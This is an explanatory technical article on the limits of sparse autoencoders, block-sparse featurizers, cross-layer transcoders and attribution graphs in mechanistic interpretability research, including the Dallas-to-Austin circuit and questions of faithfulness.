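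Rare features are hard to find because an atom has to reduce the training loss often enough to be worth learning. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that earlier work at Anthropic on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods found that a concept's frequency in the text predicts whether a dictionary learns it. If a particular coffee shop came up on one token in ten billion, the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used would contain less than one example of it on average. Olah left open whether someone could make dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient. If not, features below some frequency may be impossible to find in practice.

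The features that sparse dictionaries miss are evidence against a complete catalogue, at least one built by this method, but not against the strong hypothesis, since every missing feature could still be a direction.

### What the error contains

Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark use "dark matter" differently, to mean the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. They asked whether this error looks like features the dictionary has not learned yet.

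If a dictionary's reconstruction error comes from features it lacks, a linear function of the activation should predict that error. Suppose an activation has three independent coordinates and the dictionary has atoms for the first two. The error is then always the third coordinate, which a matrix can copy from the activation. A linear function can't predict the error when the dictionary has the right atom but drops features below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, a feature at strength 0.4 is lost, leaving an error of 0.4, while one at 0.9 is kept, leaving no error. The error grows with the feature's strength up to the cut-off and then falls to 0, which no linear function does.

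Engels and colleagues tested this on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries published by other researchers. A linear map predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. A linear probe predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Shrinkage could explain only part of this. The copies were about 10% shorter than the originals, but an error from shrinkage alone would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the predicted errors had a similarity of about 0.5.

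The part of the error that a linear map can predict shrinks as dictionaries grow. The remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, does not shrink in the middle layers they studied if the number of active atoms is fixed. For example, suppose a small dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts half of that, while a larger dictionary leaves 15% unexplained and the map predicts a third. Nonlinear error is then 10% of the variance in both cases. In some other layers it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though fewer dictionaries were available there. Allowing more active atoms also reduced it.

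Gao and colleagues had already found that as dictionaries grow, their error follows a curve that levels off above zero. They suspected that activations contain something denser than sparse features, such as random noise. Engels and colleagues also found that large and small dictionaries do badly on the same tokens.

Several experiments suggest that the nonlinear error is a different kind of thing:

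- **A second dictionary learns it less well.** A dictionary trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear error. Its atoms were also about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test.
- **A better encoder hardly helps.** Gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search similar to matching pursuit, cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.
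- **Other dictionaries explain a little of it.** Dictionaries for the layers that feed into the activation predicted 4–14% of it.

Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back into the model and found that each improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so leaving out the nonlinear part makes the predictions worse.

The experiments don't show that the nonlinear error consists of non-linear features. The error depends on the dictionary as well as on the network, and the dictionary's own output predicts half of the nonlinear part, which is partly true by construction. One test even favours the linear representation hypothesis, because a linear probe predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength *c*, its squared length is the sum of *c*²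 over the features present. Each term equals *c* times the feature's strength, so a linear probe can predict the total.

The test would miss some curved features, though. A circle centred on zero would fail it, because any linear reading averages to zero around the circle. But the circles of days that Engels found earlier also share a direction for intensity, which a linear probe can read, so such a feature would pass the test although it isn't one-dimensional.

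### Harmful intent, with and without a dictionary

A dictionary can also lose information that a simple probe easily recovers. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well different detectors identified harmful intent in users' prompts from a model's activations. They tested each detector on prompts like those in its training set and on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both. The best single atom couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 atoms fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

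Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructed activations, and it too did worse on unfamiliar prompts than the probe on the original activations. Choosing better atoms therefore couldn't have closed the gap, because the reconstruction had already lost information that mattered. After this and other disappointing results, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison is fairly favorable to the linear representation hypothesis, since harmful intent did have a good direction in the original activations, but the dictionary didn't preserve it.

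*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a simplified model of how sparsity can cause such losses. In it, activations during reasoning have the form *a*·*v* + *b*·*g*, where *v* is a fixed direction that always accompanies reasoning and *g* is a random vector, spread evenly over many other directions, that carries what differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. If *a* and *b* are 1 and *g* spreads over 100 directions with an average squared length of 1, the activation's component along *v* is 1, while its components along the other 100 directions are typically about 0.1 in size.

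An encoder with a cut-off of 0.3 keeps *v* and discards nearly everything else, although *g* makes up half of the activation's squared length on average. A researcher would find a clean "reasoning" atom but lose what distinguishes one line of reasoning from another. A linear probe on the raw activation can still add up a hundred small readings that fall below the cut-off.

### Whether the atoms are the network's own units

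A catalogue of features would be most useful if it had one correct set of entries. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that don't divide further. They tested completeness by moving atoms from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar atoms in the smaller dictionary. Others improved the reconstruction when added without removing any, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

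Leask and colleagues tested whether atoms divide further by training a second sparse autoencoder on the atoms of the first, treating each atom as an activation. Many atoms were combinations. One for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that researchers should either look for canonical units in another way or choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

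The same pressure that favours "red square" over "red" plus "square" also produces gaps in general atoms. David Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 as feature absorption, using the first letter of a word because it is easy to check. An atom may appear to mean "starts with S" and activate on almost every such word, yet fail to activate on "short". The dictionary has a separate atom for "short" that already includes the S direction, and training favours one active atom over two. A list of the texts that activate the general atom would not show the exception. If the atom stood for deception instead of a letter, someone using it as an alarm would not know which cases it missed.

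Researchers at Anthropic drew a related distinction in July 2024. Specificity is how likely a concept is to be present when an atom is active, and sensitivity is how likely the atom is to be active when the concept is present. Reading an atom's top examples checks only specificity. To estimate sensitivity, they had a version of Claude rate 160,000 short pieces of text for relevance to a concept, then checked how often the atom was active on the relevant ones. They found that their labels for the atoms were imperfect and saw some evidence that several atoms jointly cover a broad topic.

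The atoms a dictionary learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in these weights. For dictionaries with about 131,000 atoms, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the atoms appeared in both runs. They saw the same effect across three models, several layers and two datasets, and it was stronger for TopK than for ReLU dictionaries.

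The 30% has at least two possible explanations. The model may have far more features than the dictionary has room for, so each run finds a different sample of real ones. Or the atoms may be arbitrary divisions of something continuous. Either way, a behaviour that has no atom in one run may have one in another. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a universal list of what the model uses.

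A more basic problem is that high interpretability scores don't show that a dictionary has captured something the network learned. The usual way to score atoms at scale is to have a language model describe each one and then check how well the description predicts when the atom is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores don't separate trained networks from random ones. This can happen because text is highly structured before any network processes it, and a network with random weights still gives each word its own vector. An atom that responds to "dog" in such a network can be described perfectly, even though training had no part in it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the dictionaries themselves beat random baselines.

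Atoms can be useful without being canonical, and Anthropic still used them in June 2026 to investigate worrying behaviour in its models. With 60 active atoms per token, a 500-token reply has 30,000 active atoms to read. To reduce this number, participants in Anthropic's fellows programme averaged the activations over each reply and trained a dictionary on the averages, so that each reply has only 60 active atoms. A language model comparing the two descriptions of a reply preferred the averaged one 77% of the time. But the averaged atoms picked out the right reply from ten candidates only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the per-token atoms. People who use atoms this way want leads to follow up, so a partial list is often good enough.

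### Tiles on a curve

Bhalla and colleagues propose that a single cause lies behind several of these problems. They model an activation as a sum of a few points, each on its own manifold. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary linear picture. If some are circles or curves, a dictionary of directions can represent them in three ways. The numbers in the table are an illustration for one circle:

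| | How atoms share the circle | Atoms in total | Active at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capture** | A small fixed group spans the circle's plane, and position is a matter of their strengths | 2 | 2 |
| **Shattering** | Each atom covers its own 30° and stays silent elsewhere | 12 | 1 |
| **Dilution** | Each atom covers 90°, with heavy overlap | 20 | 5 |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which atoms cover different patches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings.

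Two atoms can capture a circle only if their strengths can be negative. Strengths in a standard sparse autoencoder can't be, so covering a whole circle around zero takes at least three atoms. Training therefore tends to favor tiling, in which each atom covers one arc of the circle. With twelve atoms and one active at a time, a point is never more than 15° from the nearest atom, and the average squared error is about 2.3% of the variance. A dictionary can thus split a circle entirely into separate arcs and still explain nearly 98% of its variance. Good reconstruction shows that the atoms' strengths together preserve the circle, but it doesn't show that any single atom represents "day of the week".

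Bhalla and colleagues also prove that a sparse dictionary can capture a manifold. If a dictionary contains *k* atoms that span the manifold's *k*-dimensional space, and no two atoms overlap by more than 1/(2*k* − 1), a good reconstruction has to rely on those *k* atoms. The overlap limit is about 0.33 for a circle, which needs two dimensions, and 0.14 for a shape that needs four. The theorem assumes a step-by-step search for the atoms, not the simple encoder of a sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained sparse autoencoder will capture the manifold.

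To see what dictionaries learn in training, they built synthetic data from known shapes. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and helices, made six versions of each, and placed all 48 at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points on four shapes. They then trained TopK dictionaries with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active, and measured how well a few atoms could reconstruct one shape's contribution.

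Capture was best when about four atoms could be active, and it worsened in both directions. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with many more, the dictionary used redundant atoms for each point, which caused dilution. The benchmark is easier than a real layer because, by my count, all 48 shapes together need only about 126 dimensions, so they could fit in the space without any superposition.

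On Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts with a natural scale or order, such as colours, temperatures, ages, years and days. They first checked that the model uses the shapes these concepts form in its activations. For instance, moving an activation along the temperature curve shifted the model's next word smoothly from "freezing" to "burning". They then applied the benchmark's test to the dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. The rebuilt shapes improved as more atoms were allowed, and stopped improving only well past the number of dimensions each shape occupies. They conclude that current dictionaries dilute manifolds, spreading each one over more atoms than it has dimensions.

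Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, illustrates dilution with a temperature curve. An atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other. Both labels are right, but neither shows that its atom covers part of a temperature scale.

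Years are a more favourable case for sparse dictionaries. Most dictionaries learned some atoms that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade, so 1987 can be represented as "ends in 7" plus "1980s". About 30 such atoms could cover two centuries, and a person can understand each one. This description may even suit a model that adds in base ten, as Llama does.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find the groups of atoms that belong together without knowing the concepts. Comparing the atoms' directions, as Engels had done to find the circles of days and months, didn't work well because atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Recording which atoms are active together worked better. They fitted an Ising model, which gives each pair of atoms a number for how strongly one's activity favours or suppresses the other's, after accounting for the remaining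 atoms. Within a group, these numbers are positive under capture, negative under shattering and mixed under dilution.

The method recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But the comparison with other methods used only nine atoms from three concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround.

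### How much curvature explains

According to Bhalla and colleagues, tiling explains three earlier disappointing results. Dictionaries differ between seeds because a curve can be tiled in many equally good ways. In the circle example, rotating all twelve atoms by 15° gives a different dictionary with the same error. Steering with one atom is brittle because it pushes the activation off the curve. Automated descriptions of individual atoms are poor because only the group has a clear meaning.

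They have some direct evidence on the first point. The atoms' directions matched poorly across dictionaries of different designs. But when they looked only at activations on one particular manifold, the dictionaries agreed closely on where each point lay, so the shape was stable even though the atoms differed. However, they had picked out these manifolds beforehand. Nobody has shown that most of the 70% of atoms that Paulo and Belrose couldn't match belong to curves, and an oversupply of rare one-dimensional features would produce the same instability.

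Tiling doesn't explain the DeepMind result either. Tiling spreads a curve's information over many atoms but preserves it, so a probe on the reconstructed activations should still have worked. Dictionaries therefore lose some information as well as organising it badly.

Replacing directions with points, as the SpaDE encoder does, doesn't help. In the same experiments, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations. Bhalla and colleagues prove that points have an inherent limitation when several manifolds are active at once. Each point can only represent a whole combination, such as "Tuesday and red", so seven days and ten colours would need 70 points but could be represented with 17 directions.

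### Dictionaries made of blocks

A different remedy keeps addition and changes the atom. In a block-sparse featurizer, each entry of the dictionary is a small group of directions, usually two to four, that are active or inactive together. For each block *g*, the encoder reads the activation along all of the block's directions, which gives a short list of numbers *z*_g. It keeps the *k* blocks whose lists have the greatest length and sets the others to zero. The decoder then adds up the surviving blocks:

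*x̂* = *z*₁*D*₁ + *z*₂*D*₂ + … , with at most *k* of the *z*_g different from zero

Here *D*_g holds the directions of block *g*. The numbers within a block can be negative, so one block with two directions can represent the whole circle of days. Monday, at (1, 0), and Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), both activate the block with length 1, and the two numbers determine which day it is. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes selection as sparse across concepts but dense within each one.

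Fel and colleagues trained three versions of the method, which differ in how they choose blocks and whether they force the directions within a block to be orthogonal. On artificial sums of manifolds, the blocks explained 93–97% of the variance in each manifold's contribution, out of a possible 99%, while a TopK sparse autoencoder explained about 53%. The test data exactly matched the method's assumption, so this mostly confirms that the method works as intended.

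The true features of real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Much of the description identifies which dictionary entries are active. If 20 blocks are active in a dictionary of 10,000 blocks with three directions each, identifying them takes about 205 bits. Identifying 60 single directions out of 30,000 takes about 620 bits. But larger blocks need more numbers to describe the position inside them. On DINOv3, the total was lower for blocks than for single directions at every dictionary size tested, and lowest with two to four directions per block. Even blocks with 16 directions used only about three on average.

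The researchers also revisited a well-known result on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, in which separate neurons detect curves of different orientations. A sparse autoencoder finds more such detectors, each for a narrow range of orientations, whereas one block covered all orientations. In DINOv3, another block varied with the amount of sunlight on an object, whatever the object was, as they moved a simulated sun around it.

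These results support Olah's revised version of the hypothesis, in which features add and scale but need not be one-dimensional. They count against the strong hypothesis for the image models studied, if a shorter description is a good sign of the right unit. That assumption may not hold, because a block saves bits whenever its directions tend to be active together, whether or not they form one concept. Blocks could therefore bundle separate features that merely co-occur, as atoms do.

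*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, one block can hold an entire multidimensional feature and every optimal solution recovers the space the feature occupies. Its training objective also penalises blocks that use more dimensions than they need. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) adds guidance from the objects in an image.

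Blocks would make a catalogue shorter and less fragmented, but harder to read. A person can label an atom with a phrase, but has to work out what varies within a block. The block's axes don't show this, because they are arbitrary and can be rotated without changing the block. Blocks would not make rare features easier to find, because a block for one coffee shop would need examples just as an atom does.

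The evidence for blocks also comes from image models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language or video poorly if applied directly, because the structure there may be hierarchical or unfold over time. They argue that each kind of geometry needs its own kind of dictionary. Choosing the right one would then require knowing something about how the network stores its concepts, which is what researchers had hoped to learn from the dictionary.

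## Rebuilding a network's computation from dictionary features

A dictionary describes what an activation contains, but not how the next layer uses it. Researchers have therefore tried to build circuits from dictionary features, with connections that a person can inspect one at a time.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

With sparse autoencoders trained before and after an MLP layer, no single number describes the connection between two atoms, because one atom's effect on another passes through the layer's neurons and can depend on other atoms. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(*j* + *s* − 1), where *j* is the strength of "Michael Jordan" and *s* the strength of "sport". Raising *j* from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the neuron's output if *s* is 1 and nothing if *s* is 0.

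A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, as a sum of a few atoms. Each atom reads one direction from the input, applies a cut-off and writes another direction to the output. The cut-off is then the only non-linear step, and the connection from an early atom to a later one is a dot product between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

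Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its atoms reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. For layer 3, for example, the strengths *a*₃ and the predicted MLP output *ŷ*₃ are:

*a*₃ = JumpReLU( *E*₃*x*₃ )

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Here *x*₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, *E*₃ contains the directions that layer 3's atoms read, and *D*₁₃ contains the directions that layer 1's atoms write into the output of layer 3. Training minimises the prediction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

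Letting each atom write to several layers shortens the chains a person has to follow. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a path of seven Copenhagen atoms that passed the same information along. The cross-layer version merged them into atoms in the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, merging can also hide real interactions between atoms. The ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark atoms strengthening each other, but the cross-layer graph did not.

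### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million atoms for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then built a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers but uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLPs. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial cases, the test included only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

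The match isn't better partly because errors accumulate. Each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong activations from the layers before it, and the transcoder wasn't trained on such activations.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore corrected the replacement model in two ways, which gives a local replacement model:

- **Error nodes.** At each layer and token, they added back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, as a constant.
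- **Frozen attention and normalisation.** An attention head first sets its attention pattern, meaning how much each token takes from each earlier one, and then moves information accordingly. Layers also divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues fixed both the patterns and the divisors at the values the original model had computed for that prompt.

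Freezing the attention patterns and normalization divisors makes everything between two atoms linear, so each connection has a definite weight on that prompt. Adding back the transcoder's error makes the model reproduce the original's activations and output exactly. This match is not evidence for the atoms, because the same correction would work just as well for a transcoder with random atoms.

### One atom's input

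An attribution graph records how the local replacement model reaches its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active atoms, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. An edge from one atom to another is the strength of the first multiplied by the weight of the connection. An atom's reading is the sum of the edges that lead into it, as in this made-up example:

| Source | Strength | Connection | Contribution |
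|---|---|---|---|
| An upstream atom | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Another upstream atom | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Error node | | | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | | **0.75** |

The error node supplies a third of the total. If the atom's cut-off is 0.6, the atom is active, but the two upstream atoms add up to only 0.5 and would not have activated it alone. The graph would then show two meaningful causes for an atom that is active only because of an unexplained one. An error node has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace its contribution further back.

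To measure how much error nodes matter across a whole graph, Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute size of every edge and scaled each node's inputs to add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 63%, 11% and 26%. Multiplying the shares along a path gives that path's influence on the output. They computed two scores from this:

- **Completeness** is the share of input that comes from atoms and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.
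- **The replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that goes all the way back to the tokens of the prompt.

On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Error nodes therefore supplied 20% of the weighted input, and 39% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes. Single-layer transcoders with the same total number of atoms had a completeness of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37. The replacement score is lower than completeness because the unexplained share grows with each step of a path. If atoms explain 80% of the input at every step, they explain 64% of a two-step path and 51% of a three-step path.

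Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and cutting it to 55 nodes lowered this to 0.70. They then group related atoms by hand. When the model had to form an acronym from a title containing "Digital", three atoms responded to that word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one.

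### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

In the attribution graph, atoms for Dallas activate atoms for Texas, while atoms for "capital" activate atoms that promote naming a capital. These two paths meet at atoms that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route.

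The graph describes the local replacement model, so they tested its claims by changing groups of atoms in the original:

| Change | Effect on other atoms | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, but "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes | |
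| Suppress "say a capital" | | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | | Sacramento |

In the last test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the California atoms from a separate prompt about Oakland, and the model supplied California's capital itself. This test is the most convincing because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. Similar swaps worked for other places, though places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

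The suppression tests are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers usually had to set atoms to a negative multiple of their normal strength, because setting them to zero often had too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the atoms capture only part of each mechanism. They also note that such an experiment will almost always confirm a direct connection, since the intervention writes the same direction that the next atom reads. The experiment is more informative about whether the later steps follow.

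Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are all successes, which they present as existence proofs, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The failures may matter more for safety, because a transcoder is likely to predict badly on text unlike its training data, and an attacker might use such text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

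### A replication on a known circuit

Nobody knew the correct circuit beforehand in the Dallas example, so a better test of the method is a mechanism that researchers have already worked out another way. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

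Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an independent attempt to recover this circuit. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 atoms on GPT-2 Small. The transcoder reached a token accuracy of 59% with an average of 79 active atoms. They built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the most influential atoms, and checked how each affected the predicted year for about 100 starting years.

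Many of the atoms were relevant, and their most activating texts often came just before a larger number. But the description was messier than the one from 2023:

- One of the most influential atoms promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790.
- Another affected the prediction only for starting years from 06 to 14, and a third only for 11.
- One promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task, yet ranked 14th of 137 in influence.
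- One promoted even numbers after odd ones. It was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

The narrow atoms look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons found in 2023 do. Since those neurons cover a wide range of years, the transcoder may be causing the fragmentation, much as a dictionary can split a smooth curve into tiles. The choice of atoms may also be a cause. Goodfire's researchers picked atoms from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined statistics from many. Goodfire suggests that combining statistics from many prompts with a transcoder might give a cleaner circuit.

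### Bringing attention back in

An attribution graph built with frozen attention patterns doesn't explain why a token attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that a head attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option the model had marked as correct, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

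Extending the method to attention patterns is possible in principle because the score a head gives to a pair of tokens is also made of simple parts. If the current token has atoms with strengths *a*ᵢ and an earlier token has atoms with strengths *b*ⱼ, then, leaving out errors and normalisation:

score = sum over all pairs of *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ × *w*ᵢⱼ

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ depends on the two atoms and the head's matrices. Suppose the current token has an atom for "this word is Aunt", "Sally" has one for "the previous word was Aunt", both have strength 1, and the weight for this pair is 5. "Sally" then scores 5. If the only other candidate scores 0, "Sally" receives over 99% of the attention because of this pair of atoms.

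The number of pairs makes this difficult. About 100 atoms are active on each token, so every head has about 10,000 pairs of atoms for each pair of tokens. Several heads may also perform one function together, in which case the scores of any single head could be misleading. A token's score also doesn't determine its attention by itself, because attention is divided among tokens. If another token also scored 5, "Sally" would get only half the attention.

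*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between dictionary atoms and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits an attention head's scores into interpretable parts in a different way and measures the share of each score that those parts leave unexplained. This share serves as an error node for attention. One of the second paper's two case studies concerns binding, such as which colour goes with which shape.

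Other work changes the dictionary or the way heads are studied. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which imitate attention layers with sparse atoms. Each atom's attention pattern is a weighted mixture of the original heads' patterns. An atom can therefore represent a job that several heads share, but the method takes the original patterns as given. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduces a tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of text rather than on one prompt.

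### The same answer by another route

A replacement model can produce the right output without computing it the way the original does. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting a list, which many algorithms do with the same result. He calls a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original network.

Sparse training can favour an unfaithful route. Imagine a network in which layer 1 turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and layer 2 turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful cross-layer transcoder has a Dallas atom that writes "Texas" and a Texas atom that writes "Austin", so two atoms are active. Alternatively, a single Dallas atom could write "Texas" into layer 1's output and "Austin" into layer 2's. It would reproduce both outputs perfectly, and the sparsity penalty would be lower. The two can be told apart only by changing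 the middle step:

| Input to layer 2 | Original network | Single Dallas atom |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas", as normal | Austin | Austin |
| "Texas" removed | No capital | Austin |
| "Texas" replaced by "California" | Sacramento | Austin |

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports this kind of failure in a small logical network whose true circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that matched its behaviour. The direct connections from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku could therefore be either a real shortcut or a result of the transcoder skipping a step. The evidence for the route through Texas is stronger because the swap to California changed the original model's answer.

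Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness more broadly. On 20 prompts, they removed each atom in turn and compared the effect on later atoms with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which connections matter. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the true effect. After several more layers, the agreement was much worse, and the predicted size of the effect could be very inaccurate.

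Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were slightly less faithful on this test. Low reconstruction error therefore can't replace a test of mechanism. Even a transcoder with zero error on its training data could compute something different from the original network on unfamiliar inputs.

We can rule out a rival route only with an intervention for which the two routes would give different results, as in the table above. To support a whole graph, the replacement would have to predict such results at every intermediate step, on unfamiliar inputs, at normal strengths and with attention allowed to change in response. Ameisen and colleagues similarly say that a graph should ideally predict how changing any atom at any layer affects any other, but that their own tests are much coarser. They usually changed whole groups of atoms and reported the range of layers where the effect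 was largest.

### One prompt and the whole model

In their study of line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues describe an attribution graph as a kind of execution trace. An execution trace lists the steps a program took on one input, but doesn't show what the program would do on another. An account of the whole model would need connections that hold for every input.

In a transcoder, the dot product between what one atom writes and what another reads is the same on every prompt, at least for the path that runs directly through the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues call these dot products virtual weights. They are hard to use because the millions of atoms that share the stream interfere with each other. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked atoms that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

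One way to filter out this interference is to multiply each weight by how strongly the first atom tends to be active when the second is:

adjusted weight = *V* × (mean of *a*₁*a*₂) / (mean of *a*₂)

If two atoms are always either absent or present at strength 1, a weight of 0.5 between them becomes 0.2 when the first is present in 40% of the cases where the second is. A weight of 2 between atoms that never occur together becomes 0. A weight of −3 between an atom and one that it always silences also becomes 0, although that connection may be important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, atoms for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and atoms for familiar names switch them off. A graph for one prompt also misses such connections, because it shows only active atoms.

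The global approach has worked best on addition. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined only the atoms active on them. Most of the connections between these atoms then made sense. For example, atoms for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feed atoms for "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues found that one such atom in Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same job in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995 and the numbering counts from 1959, so the model has to add 36 and 59 to predict the year. When they replaced the atom with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

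These lookup atoms partly reflect how transcoders and MLPs compute. An atom's reading is a sum of contributions from its inputs, so its readings for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must have the same total as its readings for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. An atom that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So no atom can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the lookup atoms provide the intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that atoms may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation. Feucht and colleagues instead describe addition in Llama 3.1 8B through angles on circles.

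Outside arithmetic, it is harder to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no atom that was active on all of them. The atoms also became more specific as the dictionary grew. Two graphs can therefore share no atoms even if the model uses the same mechanism on both prompts.

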